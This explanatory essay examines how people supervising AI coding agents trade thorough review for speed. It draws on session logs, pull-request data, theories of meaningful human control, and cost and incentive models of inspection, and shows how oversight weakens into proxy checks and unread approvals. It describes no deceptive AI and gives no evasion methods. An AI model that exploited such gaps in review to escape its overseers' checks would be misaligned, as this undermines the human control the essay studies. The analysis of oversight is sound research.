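# Efficient rather than perfect oversight: how people who supervise AI systems trade thorough checking for speed

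## What supervising an AI system involves and why not everything gets checked

Human oversight of an AI system means noticing and correcting its mistakes before, during or after it acts. A radiologist does this when she corrects an AI-generated report on a scan, and a programmer does it when he reads AI-written code before it goes into a product. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which has high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis in mind, formally defines oversight as something people do on purpose to sufficiently reduce the risks of using a system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when they see reason to, and the oversight is effective if harms become less likely or less severe. The definition doesn't require people to check everything, and it allows for the economic requirements that organisations also have to meet.

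In practice, people leave much of AI systems' work unchecked, mostly because these systems now produce it faster than anyone can verify it. This is clearest in software development, because programmers' tools record who changed what and when.

### One task, from instruction to merged change

Suppose an online shop's checkout page accepts expired discount codes, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files, to reach a goal a person set. A program that only completes the line a programmer is typing is not an agent. The steps in this example are ordinary, and the developer can check something at four of them.

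Before she makes the request, she can set limits on the agent. She might keep a file of standing instructions for it, list files it must never delete, or confine it to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where mistakes do no damage. She sets these limits up once and they apply to every later task, but they protect only against failures she has thought of.

She can then ask for a plan. The agent proposes to find the function that validates codes, compare the expiry date with today's date, and add tests. No code exists yet, so she can object in one sentence. If she thinks to ask "today's date where?", she will catch a mistake that would be much harder to see later.

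The agent starts work: it searches the shop's code, edits two files and runs some commands. She can read the log as it scrolls past and interrupt. Depending on her settings, the agent also stops before certain actions and shows her a permission prompt, a request to approve or refuse that one action. There can be a lot to watch. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs, and counted about 2 million agent actions against 229,000 human instructions, or nearly nine actions per instruction. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. They objected afterwards, with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed, in 45.7%. So most correcting in these sessions happened once the agent had stopped. (That need not mean that nobody was watching, since a person who sees nothing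 wrong has no reason to interrupt.)

Post hoc review comes last, when the agent has finished and someone checks the result. The agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. The developer decides how much to review. According to *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user can have the tool accept an agent's edits automatically, click "Accept All", accept them file by file, or reject or rewrite them by hand. Our developer sees that all the tests pass and merges the changes. She has made a proxy check, meaning she checked something easier than the output itself. A plan or a summary can also serve as a proxy.

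The agent compared the expiry date with the date on the company's server in London. If a customer in Los Angeles enters a code at five in the afternoon on its last day, the code is refused because it is already the next day in London. The tests missed this because they all assumed London time. This is an escaped error, one that passes the check and takes effect. The detection rate of a check is the share of real errors that it catches. If ten changes contain one error each and the tests expose seven, the rate is 70% and three errors escape. Outside an experiment, the rate is hard to measure because nobody can count the errors that haven't been found.

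The four points come from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, for which Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked developers what they did before, during and after an agent's run. The questions therefore partly shaped the scheme, which the researchers treat as a way of organising the material. It applies to other AI systems with some gaps. A hospital that uses a tool to flag bleeding in head scans can set limits on which scans the tool reads and what score triggers an alert, and a radiologist can review each result, but the tool has no plan for anyone to discuss.

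### How fast agents write and how fast people read

Could the developer have read every line instead? For one small fix, certainly. The difficulty is the pace at which the next changes arrive.

In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues measured, a developer and an agent working together took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines (lines the developer saved into the project's history), or about 1,100 lines an hour. Where the agent wrote practically all of the code, the median was 10.7 minutes, or about 560 lines an hour.

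The figures for careful reading are much older. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) draws on research into code inspection, a formal procedure in which people prepare and then go through a program looking for errors. The usual rule limits an inspection to two hours for a module of 200 to 400 lines, so a hundred lines take half an hour to an hour to inspect. That is about three to eleven times as long as they took to produce.

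People can read faster than that, but they find fewer errors per line. The same work reports measurements by Russell from 1991, in which inspectors found 3.7 errors per 100 lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5 at 450 and 0.8 at 750. If the code was about equally faulty at each speed, the fastest inspectors caught roughly a fifth of the errors that the slowest would have caught in the same code. Even the fastest inspectors read more slowly than the joint sessions produced code.

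The comparison is rough. Russell's inspectors worked decades ago, on code that people had written, and a formal inspection is slower than the reading most programmers do. The logs come from early adopters, some of the lines in the joint sessions are the developer's own, and Baumann and colleagues call their time measures imperfect proxies that do not fully account for the user's time. The gap would be wider for anyone who wanted to read all the code that agents produced, because only 59.4% of it survived into the committed version. A quick reader could perhaps keep up with the slower sessions, at 560 lines an hour, but judging by Russell's numbers, would probably miss more errors at that speed.

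Pull request records are consistent with this, although they are harder to interpret. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in a curated set were merged within six minutes of their creation. At inspection pace, a reviewer can read ten to twenty lines in that time. Pull requests that drew a review or a comment took a median of 2.2 hours. Other programs may have made some of the fast merges, and the records do not distinguish them from people. Some developers will also have read the code before the pull request existed.

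According to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), pull requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, waited a median of 12.6 hours for their first human review. That figure covers only pull requests with review records. Just 5.4% of pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those from GitHub's Copilot have such records. The rest may have been reviewed, but there is no record of it.

### Settling for good enough

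People had to act on incomplete checks long before AI systems existed, and two older bodies of theory describe how they do it.

Economists pictured a rational person as someone who knows the available options, can compute where each one leads, and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people make such computations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a kind of rationality, known as bounded rationality, that fits the information and computing power people actually have.

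Simon's example is a man selling a house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Simon argued that the seller can rationally treat offers of $16,000 and $25,000 as both satisfactory, even though the second is better, because he may have to accept or refuse each offer before he sees the next. So he sets a price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), gave the general rule that the chooser forms an aspiration for how good an option he should find, and stops searching as soon as he finds one that meets it. Simon called this satisficing. To calculate how long to go on searching, the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search, in a situation that was already too complex for him to work out in full.

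A developer reviewing a pull request is also searching for something, a reason not to merge, and she stops when she feels sure enough. Simon added that aspirations change with experience, rising where good options are plentiful and falling in a harsher environment. If the same is true of reviewers, a person with forty pull requests waiting may come to accept less assurance than she did with four, without deciding to.

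Unlike the seller, who can see the price, the developer cannot see whether the code is correct, only signs that it is, such as passing tests. In his lecture, Simon says people also make intractable decisions manageable by replacing an abstract goal with a tangible one whose achievement they can observe and measure. The developer's abstract goal was for the code to treat every customer correctly, and her tangible goal was for all tests to pass. She reached her aspiration level on the tangible goal but was wrong to think the code had met the abstract one.

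Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, developed a related idea by studying accidents. *The ETTO Principle* (Hollnagel, 2013) describes the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, in which people and organisations practically always trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against what they spend doing it. Nobody can maximise both efficiency and thoroughness, and an activity can't be expected to succeed without a minimum of each. People favour efficiency when output has priority and thoroughness when safety does.

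Hollnagel illustrates the risk with a case from a 1931 book on industrial accidents. A circular-saw operator was told to push boards past the blade with a stick, but used his fingers instead. In Hollnagel's breakdown of the job, three of the seven steps were picking up the stick, placing it on the board and removing it, so using his fingers did save effort. He worked this way about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times in all, without being hurt before he lost his thumb.

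Hollnagel argues that the accident and the 1,500 successes came from the same way of working, but that people investigate only the accident. Afterwards everyone agrees that the operator should have been thorough, though on the other days they expected him to be quick as well. Hollnagel concludes that making the trade-off is never wrong in itself. That seems right, but it does not settle how much thoroughness a person should give up for speed. The long run of safe passes was decent evidence that any single pass was unlikely to end badly, but it was no evidence of how bad the injury would be, which the operator could have known on the first day.

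Hollnagel lists rules of thumb such as "Normally OK, no need to check", "Will be checked by someone else" and "Has been checked by someone else". The last two can both apply to the same pull request, when the developer who submits it counts on the reviewer to check it and the reviewer assumes that the developer has already read it.

*Caveat promptor*, a blog post from October 2025, applies the trade-off to coding agents. Using an agent would be pointless if reviewing its code took as long as writing it by hand, so developers are always under pressure to review less. They learn where agents tend to go wrong and concentrate on those places. Eventually they miss an error that contributes to an outage, and their managers remind everyone to be careful. The post argues that such reminders do nothing for reliability because the pressure to review less remains. It offers no measurements for this,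 and a reminder might well help for a week or two, but the argument does explain how sensible people can miss errors without being lazy.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they opt for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers rely on checks that seem good enough and do not try to follow everything the agent does. Depending on the circumstances, this can be a sound use of limited time or a failure to supervise.

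## What theories of meaningful human control ask of a supervisor

Judging whether a supervisor has used limited time well or failed to supervise requires a standard for what supervision should achieve. The best-known candidate is "meaningful human control", a phrase from a debate about weapons.

### From weapons to a general theory

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the harm weapons do, called in 2013 for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the objections behind this demand. Critics doubted that machines could tell soldiers from civilians or judge whether an attack was proportionate. Some thought it wrong to let a machine decide over life and death, however well it did so. And if such a weapon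 killed the wrong people, there might be nobody to hold responsible, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap.

The principle won wide support among governments and scholars, but nobody had a detailed account of what made control meaningful. Most agreed that a human presence was not enough, because someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on may have no idea what the button will do. One proposal was that commanders could keep control through careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures. Others insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. People who use coding agents face a similar choice between setting limits in advance and approving each action.

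Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the phrase "meaningful human control" has since spread well beyond weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their account to cover self-driving cars and decisions based on machine learning too.

### Tracking and tracing

One account of meaningful human control starts from a theory of ordinary human action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and would have responded to strong reasons for acting otherwise. An agoraphobic person who stays indoors while someone in the street needs help may see the reason to go out but be unable to act on it. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, so they can't blame it for the result.

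Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the theory to a larger unit made up of a machine, its interfaces and the people who design and operate it. They arrive at two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose you watch Federer win match point against Nadal in the Wimbledon final and switch off the television, but rain had stopped play and the broadcaster was showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's match too. Your belief that he won is true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so it doesn't track the result.

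For a military system M and the claim P that there are children at the target, the factual half of tracking comes to this:

- If P were true, M would report P.
- If P were false, M would not report P.

The system must also act on the reasons of the people responsible. A weapon meets this tracking condition with respect to children if it would detect them whenever they were present, and would then hold its fire because killing them would go against its commander's reasons. An image classifier that separates wolves from huskies by the snow in the background may label every test picture correctly, but it fails the condition because it would label a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in practice people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they don't say where it should lie.

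Tracing means that we can always follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who was in a position to understand the system and answer for it. A drunk driver who crashes is in no state to control the car, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, the crash would not trace back to him.

When a machine is involved, the chain of responsibility includes more people. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, and pilots defer to them by default in a split-second emergency. A pilot has no time to think at that moment, but he could have checked beforehand whether the system would let him do what he ought to do. If he neglected to check, he may be responsible for a collision, but if he reasonably relied on engineers or inspectors who had not done their part, they may be responsible instead.

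A weapon would fail the tracing condition if it kept learning after delivery in ways its designers could not foresee and its operators could not observe. Even then, one could argue, as with the coin, that whoever knowingly fielded an unpredictable weapon is responsible for it, so the condition may be easier to meet than it looks.

### Conditions for designers and supervisors

Tracking and tracing are too abstract to build from. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control*, derived four properties that designers can aim for:

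- The designers have explicitly defined the morally significant situations in which the system should operate.
- The people and the AI system have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of each other and of the situation.
- A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
- There are explicit links between what the AI system does and the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

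These properties belong to the whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, look instead at the individual supervisor. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and identify four things a supervisor needs in order to reduce it.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference, and what it requires depends on the setting. The supervisor of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the supervisor of a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A stop button that doesn't work gives only a "pseudo-option". Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which a severely sleep-deprived person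 may lack. Fitting intentions means that the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. Someone who uses an admissions system to mark down applicants of a particular race may meet the other three conditions, but his oversight is not effective.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On their account, an effective supervisor is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call a supervisor effective if she is effective enough for her context, but they leave open how much is enough.

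Most of this literature uses "control" and "oversight" loosely. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish the two and call them together supervision. Control is operational, acting before or during a system's use to prevent failures. Oversight either takes place afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs the damage, or gives people incentives to prevent the next one. For example, a spending limit built into a purchasing agent is control, and a monthly audit of its purchases is oversight. To stop the next bad purchase, the auditors need some form of control, such as a lower limit. Manheim and Homewood's definition of oversight is narrower than that of Gaube and colleagues, who also count a radiologist correcting a report before it does harm.

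### Ten minutes for 2,000 lines

Suppose the agent at the online shop has rewritten the code for refunds. The change is 2,000 lines long, all the tests pass, and the developer has ten minutes before the release. She reads the agent's summary, skims two files that look important and approves the change. Inspecting all of it at the usual pace of formal inspection would have taken her 10 to 20 hours. When a customer has paid partly with a gift card and partly by credit card, the new code wrongly refunds only the credit card part, and no test covers this error.

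She has causal power, since she can refuse to merge the change and can reverse it later. If her manager would merge it whatever she said, her approval would be a pseudo-option. But she lacks epistemic access, because a summary and some spot checks don't give her enough knowledge of code that decides how much money people get back. Sterz and colleagues don't ask for perfect knowledge, and the same checks might have been enough if the 2,000 lines had only renamed a few things throughout the code.

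The developer probably has self-control, though she may not if this is her last approval of a long day. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion as a threat to self-control, and time pressure as a threat to causal power and epistemic access. Her intentions are in some conflict, because she wants the refunds to be right but also wants the release to go out. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict for a personnel manager who has to guard against unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates. Even if we assume the developer meets both of these conditions, she isn't an effective supervisor of this change, because effectiveness requires all four.

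The case satisfies the designers' properties less well. Nobody at the shop has decided whether an agent may rewrite refund code, or what extra checks that would require, so the system has no defined domain. The agent's model of refunds left out gift cards, which the developer knows customers use, and nothing in the summary revealed the mismatch. She has the authority to refuse the change but cannot judge it properly in ten minutes, so holding her alone responsible for the error would be disproportionate. The explicit link does exist, because the project's history records the approval under her name, but it counts only if she understands that approving makes her answerable.

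Tracking roughly holds for the kinds of payment that the tests cover, but it fails for gift cards. It would fail for gift cards even if the agent had got them right, because the developer would have approved the wrong version just as readily and so, like the tennis fan, would have been right by luck.

The tracing condition is probably met. She knew that she had not read the code, so responsibility traces back to her decision to approve it anyway, and perhaps also to whoever scheduled a release with ten minutes for review. This can be reconciled with the view of Sterz and colleagues that nobody is responsible without sufficient knowledge. She did not know about the gift cards, so she is not directly responsible for that error, but she knew that she was approving unread code and can answer for that. The shop's customers are still short of money, even though someone can answer for the approval.

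Whether the developer's review counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. One can describe the inspector as overseeing a separate machine that has finished its work, or as part of a larger system that controls what leaves the factory. Similarly, the developer acts after the agent has finished but before any customer is affected. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice of description to management. If the shop counts her approval as control, it is relying on ten minutes of skimming to prevent wrong refunds. If it counts her approval as oversight, it has to prevent them another way, for instance with tests for every payment method.

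### Whether the theories require constant attention

Dhanorkar and colleagues, who published interviews with developers in 2026, argue that researchers have largely aimed for "continuous, 'meaningful' human control", which often proves impossible to scale up and has little to do with how people actually run agents. They cite five works for this, including those by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven and by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues. They see the developers' shortcuts as necessary adaptations.

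The 2018 theory does not require a supervisor to watch constantly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it does not always track its operator's reasons, provided that it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers or legislators. This condition applies no matter how many layers of software separate a person from the final effect. Tracing also allows the decisive human act to come long before the outcome, as the pilot's check does. The paper also argues that higher levels of autonomy can and should go together with human control. The four design properties do not require constant watching either, since a team can define a domain and assign responsibility before the system starts.

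The charge doesn't fit Sterz and colleagues either, whom the interviewers cite elsewhere for their idea of epistemic access. They say that a supervisor must be able to keep her attention on the task, but their example is a job watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. They conclude that such oversight would become ineffective. A better design might show the supervisor less. For example, they suggest that a tool could pick out the job applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair, so that she only has to review the rest.

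Some writers ask for more. Those who wanted an operator to decide on each attack required a human at every important decision, which is still less than constant attention. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes continuous monitoring, which it calls "real-time oversight", as one of several layers. Gaube and colleagues add a systemic layer, in which developers look for problems across many tasks, and a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. They also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which might need guardrails set up before deployment.

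So good design and assigned responsibility can, in principle, meet both the tracking and tracing conditions. The shop could write tests for every payment method, release the new refund code to a few customers first, and assign someone to watch the complaints. The developer could then spend her ten minutes checking that the tests cover the right cases, which might be a perfectly good use of the time.

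But assigning responsibility is not enough unless the system is also designed to support it. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined decision adds only a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process. In the gift card case, requiring a second person to sign the approval form would not have helped the cardholders.

Manheim and Homewood give fuel-injector pumps as an example of machines that work too fast for human oversight, so engineers control them by building in strict limits. This works because the engineers can describe the pump and every relevant situation formally. Where the context changes, or nobody has limited what a system may do, Manheim and Homewood think designing adequate controls becomes impossible, at least with present methods. A coding agent that can edit any file is much closer to this case than to the pump. Santoni de Sio and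 van den Hoven also want the tracking to be demonstrable and verifiable, and, as with the discount codes, passing tests don't establish that.

The theories are idealised, then, but not in the way that Dhanorkar and colleagues say. Under these theories, a supervisor need not watch everything if somebody has built a system that deserves that trust, but nobody yet knows how to show that a general-purpose agent does. Simon's house seller could stop searching because he had a price in mind. A developer deciding whether ten minutes of checking is enough can learn from these theories what to consider, but they include no similar threshold for when to stop.

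### Missing evidence

This is partly because researchers have had little evidence with which to calibrate a threshold. Dhanorkar and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found conceptual papers and controlled experiments, the latter mostly using artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Little research examines how people oversee AI systems in real settings. Their own interviews begin to fill this gap, but they acknowledge that twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and that participants mostly gave agents fairly small tasks, which made the results easier to review. Interviews also rely on what developers say they do, so they can't measure what share of errors developers catch.

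*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a meeting of specialists in the summer of 2025 at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The report adopts the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, and its main outcome is a general framework for the structure, processes and design of oversight. To evaluate whether oversight works, one working group proposed measuring an AI system's performance with and without oversight, the time a supervisor takes to resolve a problem, the cost of the oversight, and the supervisor's mental load. The group also saw value in studies that compare designs.

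A case from another working group would suit such a comparison. A remote supervisor is responsible for a fleet of self-driving vehicles but does not monitor them continuously. The vehicles alert her to critical situations and handle anything too urgent to wait for her. The participants worried about whether she could understand a distant situation quickly enough when an alert interrupted her other work. An experimenter could vary how much information she gets before taking over and count the mistakes. But that would not settle how many mistakes are acceptable, and the seminar's legal group concluded that any threshold for sufficient oversight requires a normative judgment.

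*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube et al., 2026), written by twenty of the seminar's participants, lists how to evaluate oversight as an open problem. Gaube and colleagues applied a template for documenting oversight to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two designated supervisors would each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this risk before anyone is hired is useful, but the template does not measure how many bad decisions the two would catch.

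Neither the seminar report nor the framework singles out the shortage of workplace studies as Dhanorkar and colleagues do, though some of the problems in the framework seem hard to study outside a workplace. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly, and they mention that people who rely on AI systems gradually lose expertise. A volunteer who checks a few dozen outputs in a laboratory has no release deadline to meet and hasn't relied on an agent to write code for the past two years.

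## When a check is worth the time it takes

The theories of control leave open when a supervisor may stop checking. One way to decide is to stop when the next minute of checking would cost more than it is likely to save by catching errors. Factory inspectors face the same choice, and *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* derives a working speed for them that balances the cost of time against the cost of errors. The calculation gives a number of minutes, but it can't replace the theories of control because it doesn't account for who can answer for a mistake.

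### One item

Let p be the probability that an item, such as a pull request, contains an error, and let L be the loss if that error escapes. A check that lasts t minutes has a detection rate of d(t), and each minute costs c. The expected cost of the item is

pL(1 − d(t)) + ct

The supervisor chooses the checking time t that minimizes the sum of the expected escaped loss and the cost of the check. The expected escaped loss is the chance of an error, times the loss it would cause, times the chance that the check misses it.

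Suppose a missed error costs $2,000, a reviewer's time costs $1.50 a minute ($90 an hour), and a check lasting t minutes catches a fraction d(t) = 1 − exp(−t/10) of errors. A ten-minute check then catches 63% of errors and a twenty-minute check 86%. This curve describes a reviewer who looks in one place after another without keeping track of where she has been, so an error she hasn't found yet is as likely to turn up in the next minute as it was in the first. Iida (1984) uses the same kind of curve in search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things, and points out that when searching is expensive compared with the reward, the searcher may have to give up before finding anything.

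With this curve, one more minute catches about a tenth of the errors that remain, and so saves about a tenth of the remaining expected loss. That is worth $1.50 as long as more than $15 of expected loss remains. (In symbols, the best t is 10 ln(pL/10c), or zero if pL is below 10c.)

| Error probability | Expected loss without a check | Best check | Errors caught | Cost of the check | Expected escaped loss |
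|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $100 | 19 minutes | 85% | $28.50 | $15 |
| 1% | $20 | 2.9 minutes | 25% | $4.30 | $15 |
| 0.5% | $10 | none | 0% | $0 | $10 |

So as the AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, and escaped losses stay about the same until checking stops altogether. At an error rate of 5%, a batch of 1,000 items contains about 50 errors, and seven or eight escape. At 1% it contains about ten, and seven or eight still escape because the reviewer spends so little time on each item. Escaped losses start to fall only when p drops below 0.75%, where no check is worth its cost. Between 5% and 1%, the firm's total cost per item falls from about $43 to about $19, but the whole saving comes from reduced checking time. At 1%, even the best check saves the firm only about 70 cents compared with no check.

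The exact $15 figure depends on the shape of the curve. If the easy errors turn up first and the rest are much harder to find, long checks leave more than $15 of expected loss, and better AI does reduce escaped losses somewhat. Better AI can instead increase escaped losses if the reviewer works through the code systematically and finds errors at an even pace. Russell's code inspectors came close to this, since the number of errors they found rose almost in proportion to their reading time. Such a reviewer gets half the benefit in half the time, so she should read either everything or nothing. If a full reading takes 19 minutes and catches 85% of errors, it is worth doing only when p is above about 1.7%. If p then fell from 5% to 1%, she would stop checking, and the expected escaped loss would rise from $15 to $20.

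Some trade-off between speed and accuracy seems to be general. *The effect of speed of working on industrial inspection accuracy* describes seven studies with similar results whatever product people were inspecting. It is less certain that people find the best stopping point by themselves. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, Drury and Chi (1995) asked ten students to look for faults on circuit boards, varied the share of defective boards and the costs, and found that the students searched systematically. In *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance*, ten people did a more complex inspection task. They adjusted their decisions to the probabilities and costs, as the theory predicts, but they often fell back on simpler rules, such as always stopping after one scan, which looks more like Simon's satisficing than like minimising a cost.

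### Twice as many items

At p = 5%, a reviewer who spends 19 minutes on each item gets through 25 items in just under eight hours. Suppose the agents now produce 50 items a day of the same quality, and the firm doesn't hire anyone. She has 9.5 minutes for each item and catches 61% of the errors instead of 85%. The expected escaped loss per item rises from $15 to about $39. Output has doubled, but the expected loss for the whole day has risen more than fivefold, from $375 to about $1,940.

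If the items all look alike, sharing her time equally is the best she can do. Reading half of them for 19 minutes each and approving the rest unread would let through $57.50 per item on average. (If she could tell the risky items from the safe ones, she would do better to concentrate on the risky ones.)

The reviewer is therefore using her hours well, but the firm would save money by hiring a second reviewer. At 9.5 minutes per item, one more minute would save about $3.90 and cost $1.50. A second reviewer would cost about $710 a day and reduce escaped losses by about $1,190. Anyone who defends quick checks as a sensible use of limited time should also ask who set the limit and whether it was sensible.

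Better AI could also bring the day's escaped losses back to $375, but p would have to fall from 5% to about 1%, with the reviewer still spending 9.5 minutes on each item. At 1%, the best check takes only 2.9 minutes, so the firm might well give her more items instead. She could check about 165 in the same hours, and at $15 in escaped losses per item, the total would be almost $2,500 a day.

### How many agents one person can supervise

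A developer who runs several agents has to divide her attention while they work as well as afterwards. Robotics researchers met this problem with search robots. In 2004, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that word for the number of robots one person can control at once, and proposed that

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps making progress after a command, and interaction time is how long a person needs to spend on the robot. A driver has to steer almost constantly while the car is moving, so nobody can drive more than one car at a time. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

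Suppose a coding agent works for 20 minutes on a task, and the developer needs two minutes to set the next one. If she also gives each result a 19-minute check, her interaction time is 21 minutes and her fan-out is about one. With a three-minute check it is four, and with no check it is ten. How many agents she can supervise depends mostly on how much checking she is prepared to give up. (An earlier version of the formula, by Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, would give five instead of four, because it also counts the agent she is dealing with at the moment.)

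Drones allow a higher number because each interaction is short. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a system for supervising fleets of drones, used the formula to choose fleet sizes for a user study. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were take-offs after charging, which took about five seconds. In the other half, the pilot either rerouted the drone, which took about 51 seconds, or steered it by hand, which took about 38. The average interaction therefore took between 22 and 28 seconds, which gives a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12.

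For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel coding agents at Microsoft's research organisation. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Participants' highest counts ranged from three to eight, though one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. If each agent works for 20 minutes, someone running three sessions has less than seven minutes per task for instructions, questions and checking combined.

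The formula is optimistic because it treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out the problem, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and recalling takes longer when their situations differ. Eventually adding another robot brings no further benefit, and according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users reached that plateau at about eight robots.

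Robots also lose time waiting for their operator. Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to the model in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008), and the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control fell by up to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when the vehicles were highly automated and operators dealt only with exceptions, the number fell by 36%. If losses of that size applied to the developer with a fan-out of four, she could supervise between one and three agents. She may be wise to supervise fewer than her maximum, since Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in a simulation that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

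Better tools can shorten some parts of the interaction. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that shows what each agent is doing and which ones are waiting for an answer. In an experiment with 16 developers on short coding tasks, the dashboard helped them complete 63% more tasks per unit of time and run about one more agent at their peak. The developers did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. That makes sense if the dashboard mainly saves time spent choosing and recalling, while developers still have to judge the code themselves.

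Fan-out also counts how many robots stay busy, whether or not they are doing the right thing. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot can be closing in on its target quickly while driving into a dead end. A person watching from above can see the dead end, but a developer looking at a finished agent may see only passing tests, even if the refunds are wrong. Fan-out is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of agents whose work she can vouch for.

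### Paying people to stay vigilant

The analysis so far has assumed that the reviewer treats the firm's costs as her own. In a real firm, she does the work of checking, but the firm bears the loss if she misses an error. Her manager can see that she approved an item but not how carefully she read it.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, modelled this situation and found that the pay needed to keep people consistently vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to a summary by Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version.

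Suppose the firm in the example pays the reviewer a bonus for every item that is correct. In the first minute, she catches about 10% of errors. If 5% of items contain an error, that minute has a 0.5% chance of turning a wrong item into a right one. The minute costs her $1.50 in effort, so the bonus has to be at least $300 to give her a reason to start reading. If only 1% of items contain an error, it has to be at least $1,500, and at 0.5%, at least $3,000. She would collect nearly all of this money without reading anything, because the AI is nearly always right. Yin and colleagues show that, with such bonuses, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the share of items that contain an error.

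No firm would pay these sums, since even a perfect check would save only $100 an item at 5% and $20 at 1%. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager may instead delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The last choice follows from the model if reviewers respond only to pay.

How far this applies to real workplaces depends on the model's assumptions that the reviewer knows p, cares only about money and effort, and never has to pay the firm. If the firm could fine her $2,000 for each escaped error, she would bear the loss herself and choose the 19-minute check at p = 5%. The fines would average only $15 an item, but few people would take such a job.

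The firm could also use a cleverer bonus, such as a prize for a perfect month. Yin and colleagues show that if pay depends only on how many items turn out correct, it must still rise without limit as p approaches zero. But their lower bound rises much more slowly. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it only doubles when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. Actual payments could be higher than this bound, but the theorem gives less reason to expect very high pay than the $3,000 bonus does.

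Professional pride could fill some of the gap. Knowledge at Wharton argues that professional norms alone are not enough when AI rarely fails, but it cites no measurements. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, did find that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Attention can also fall for reasons unrelated to pay, such as the monotony of approving one request after another.

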